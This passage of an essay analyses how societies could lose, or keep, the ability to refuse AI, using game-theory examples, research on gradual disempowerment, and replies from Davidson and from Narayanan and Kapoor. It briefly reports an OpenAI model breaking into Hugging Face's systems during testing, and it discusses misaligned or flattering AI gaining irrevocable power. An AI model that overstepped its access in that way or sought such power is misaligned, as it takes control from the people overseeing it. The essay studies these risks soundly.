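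In the table, customers save £6 million a year through lower prices and the two firms lose £4 million, so dropping the reserves is a net gain for society unless AI failures cost customers and the public more than £2 million a year. That is quite possible if the failures leave flooded families without money for repairs, and the insurers have little reason to count those losses.

A regulator could keep both reserves in place by setting a fine of more than £3 million a year for any firm that drops its reserve. Two firms might also keep their reserves without a regulator, because each can watch the other. If one drops its reserve, it gains £3 million in the first year. If its rival then follows, it earns £2 million a year less than when both kept their reserves, so by the end of the third year it has lost more than it gained. With two thousand insurers, one firm's decision to keep its reserve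 would barely influence the others.

States can face the same choice, with military security at stake instead of profit, but no regulator can fine them all. They are also few enough to watch each other, which makes them more like the two insurers than the two thousand.

### Sensible choices with worse collective results

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to people who already use AI. Each person can check its output when the stakes require it or delegate, which here means accepting the output with little or no checking. A person does best by delegating while others check, second best when everyone checks, third best when everyone delegates, and worst by checking alone. The insurers' profits of 13, 10, 8 and 5 follow the same order.

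Hila then adapts the equation from Arthur's model of lock-in, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next:

- U = P(n)/C + rn

Here U is the payoff from delegating, n is the number of people who delegate, C is the effort it takes, and r is the benefit that each user brings to the others. P is the quality of the results. In Arthur's model, a technology's own merit stays the same as more people adopt it. Hila has P fall as n rises, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. (The text allows quality to rise at first, though the formula has it falling throughout.)

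Hila gives no numbers and writes the equation only for delegation, so this example is an illustration. Suppose there are 100 people. Delegation takes 1 unit of effort, and its quality is 18 − 0.1n. Careful use takes 2 units of effort, and its quality is always 20. In both cases, r is 0.05 for each person who works the same way.

| People who delegate | Payoff to a delegator | Payoff to a careful user |
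|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | 15 |
| 1 | 17.95 | 14.95 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| 60 | 15 | 12 |
| 99 | 13.05 | 10.05 |
| 100 | 13 | None left |

Delegators' payoffs are always 3 higher than careful users', so everyone eventually delegates, and everyone's payoff falls from 15 to 13. Anyone who then went back to careful use while the rest kept delegating would get only 10.05. The decline is also hard to anticipate. Until 60 people have switched, delegators do better than anyone did at the start, so a survey of early adopters would find them pleased.

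Hila describes two ways to avoid this outcome. A lasting minority might keep checking because they value accuracy or understanding for its own sake, or institutions might change the payoffs by requiring audits and records of where information came from. In the example, a rule that lowered delegators' payoff by more than 3 would make careful use the better choice for everyone. Hila argues that both outcomes are plausible but does not estimate how likely they are.

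Hila's responsible users still use AI, so their dilemma is about refusing individual outputs rather than AI as a whole. People who check outputs keep some of the judgement they would need to work without AI, but a society of careful users could still depend completely on AI to get as much work done as it does.

### When institutions no longer need people

People depend on companies and governments, which have so far also depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could let companies and governments stop depending on people, while people would still depend on them. They use "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want.

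People keep these systems aligned partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on human work and thought matters more, though it is less visible. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and much of their spending power, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

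Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Strikes and mutinies are ways of refusing, but they work only while the institution needs the people who refuse. Suppose a state collects £80 of every £100 in revenue from people's wages and spending, and the rest from companies. If half of its workers went on strike, it would lose £40. If highly automated companies later paid £90 and people only £10, the same strike would cost it £5. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd also loses influence if the army can send a machine instead.

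The historical evidence comes partly from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that such states become more independent of their people. They also argue that the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with co-author David Duvenaud, Duvenaud considers liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated and free citizens to compete.

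Governments sometimes look after people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has earned vast sums from oil and remained a democracy. But today's workers expect to become pensioners, so they have their own reasons to protect pensions, and Norway had built democratic institutions before it found oil. These cases suggest that established rights can outlast the need that helped create them, but they don't show that those rights would survive if a state needed hardly anyone.

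Kulveit and colleagues also warn that solving the problem in one part of society can move it to another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live without wages. But they would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, and they could lose their income if that government turned against them.

### The case that dependence is benign

Critics can reverse the power-grid comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* and argue that a society loses little by being unable to switch AI off if it never has a good reason to do so. Rich countries cannot do without electricity, and hardly anyone regrets it. A week without power would kill people, but that is a reason to build a reliable grid and put generators in hospitals, not to maintain a second economy that can run without electricity.

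Electricity also shows how a society can fix a serious fault without giving up the technology. When scientists found that burning coal was warming the planet, countries could not stop using electricity, but they could begin to generate it differently. The same may be possible with AI. But a power cut is obvious at once, while an AI system that makes subtly bad decisions could run for years before anyone noticed.

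Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand decisions to AI that decides better and shares human aims. On this view, a minister who insists on making every decision may have less control over the results than one who delegates to a system that reliably does what she wants.

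A country could assess this bargain the way the ministry would assess its reserve, by comparing the yearly cost of a fallback with the average loss it would prevent. That comparison doesn't work if the loss would be permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because nothing in later years could make up for it.

Competition between suppliers might preserve some choice even if nobody could go back to working without AI. People could leave a company whose AI served them badly, as the Pentagon left Anthropic. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests, which would help them follow decisions too complex to check alone. Competition would work best if suppliers made different mistakes, and would fail if customers all wanted the same harmful thing, such as an AI that flattered them.

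Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will spread fast enough to catch societies unprepared. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They think this last process is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. In slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. Both expect people and organisations to stay in control, with a growing share of human work devoted to directing and supervising AI. If they are right, human skills would change but not disappear.

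The argument is about how fast organisations change, so progress in AI models does not refute it. The Pentagon is a more serious counterexample. Despite strict security rules and long approval processes, it went from its first model on classified networks to using AI in a war in little more than a year. One case does not show how most hospitals or courts will behave, but it suggests that a strong enough rivalry can overcome the usual delays.

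*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Slow adoption doesn't rule out the five-step argument, which doesn't depend on speed. Slow adoption gives a society time to protect its fallbacks, but the society still has to use that time. The benefits office lost its fallbacks over three years, and nobody objected at any stage.

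Even if people lost power relative to AI, they might be better off. If humanity's share of all income fell from 100% to 10% while the economy grew fiftyfold, people would be five times richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They think the first could lead to the second if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

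Davidson doubts that people's share would fall so far. He argues that if AI did all the work, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied machines might drive those wages down to what the machines cost to run, and governments could tax the rest. He expects extreme inequality between people instead. He calls his notes very rough, and guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

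Inequality would still affect who can refuse. If a few hundred owners could switch AI off and everyone else depended on it, society as a whole could still refuse it, but most of its members could not. Greater wealth would not restore their ability to refuse, because people five times richer than today could live well and still have no way to stop a system that began to harm them.

### What the disagreement turns on

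Most of the reassuring replies assume that people can trust what the AI systems are trying to do. Davidson states this assumption explicitly, and he is far more worried about misaligned AI than about a gradual loss of control. He also expects AI to help solve misalignment, because millions of capable systems could work on it for years while the gradual loss of control unfolds.

The evidence from 2026 does not yet justify much trust. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during testing, so the incident is weak evidence of how often products in everyday use pursue the wrong aims. But OpenAI had designed and watched the test, so such a failure should have been easiest to prevent there.

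Trust can also take a long time to establish. Even if a system's aims were right, a careful buyer would want months of testing to confirm it, and a rival that skipped the tests could start using the system sooner. Competition could therefore push societies to depend on a safe system before anyone has shown that it is safe.

Anthropic shares part of this concern, although it sells AI. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. In it, the company warns that some ways of integrating AI into society would give AI systems high-stakes power that could become effectively irrevocable. It fears that people will make such choices unwisely or by accident, and wants to avoid making them for now wherever possible. It expects to allow AI more autonomy as trust grows, but considers granting irrevocable power a much larger step.

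This caution is hard to apply to dependence, because nobody may ever face a decision labelled irrevocable. The ministry left some posts unfilled and closed two offices, but it did not vote to make its drafting system permanent. A government that wanted to follow the constitution's advice would have to examine decisions about staff and buildings as well as decisions about AI.

The constitution also addresses the loss of human soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as some soldiers and officials have refused in the past. If Claude did so reliably, it could replace part of the check that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. But thousands of soldiers decide individually, while copies of one model would probably all respond alike. A single flaw in training could therefore remove the check everywhere.

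In 2026 much of the economy probably still has a non-AI fallback. British financial firms rated only about a sixth of their third-party AI uses as highly material in 2024, and many of the people who did the work before AI are still of working age. This is a reason to doubt that any large country has already lost the practical ability to refuse AI, and also a reason to act soon, before those people retire.

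A fallback that works for one organisation may fail if every organisation needs it at once. Ten hospitals might each plan to hire the same retired radiologists. But a society, unlike a single office, can abandon less important work. In an emergency, a government could move staff from advertising or tourism to processing benefits and distributing food, though it would have to train them first. The minimum acceptable service for a country is therefore much lower than its normal output, but nobody knows how much lower.

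Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Both would show how much a society uses AI, but not whether people could do the work without it. AI could produce half the GDP of two countries, but only one might have kept enough trained staff to run its hospitals without AI. Governments would also need the results of withdrawal tests in essential services.

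**Can states coordinate?** Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rival powers would keep a voluntary moratorium on AI development, because militaries want the abilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Davidson is more hopeful about agreement, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they will deal with each other repeatedly. He also expects trustworthy AI to warn leaders if they are about to lose power, which would give them a strong personal reason to cooperate.

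The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI began its 11-day pause without waiting for its competitors. But none of the American shutdown bills had become law by early December, and the British government rejected a similar power partly because people abroad could still run the same models. Neither country had to choose between AI and its security, which would be a much harder test.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that don't need every country to agree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. Their main concern is misuse, but the same reasoning supports keeping fallbacks in many separate organisations, so that if one failed, the others would still work.

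States may also find it easier to keep fallbacks than to give up AI. The insurers would each pay £3 million a year for a reserve, but would probably go out of business if they stopped using AI while their competitors carried on. A country could keep enough caseworkers to pay its poorest citizens, and enough engineers to run its water supply by hand, without needing an agreement with anyone. It would lose some money and very little military strength. A human fallback would be worth much less to its armed forces, because an enemy with AI could attack as soon as they had to rely on that fallback.
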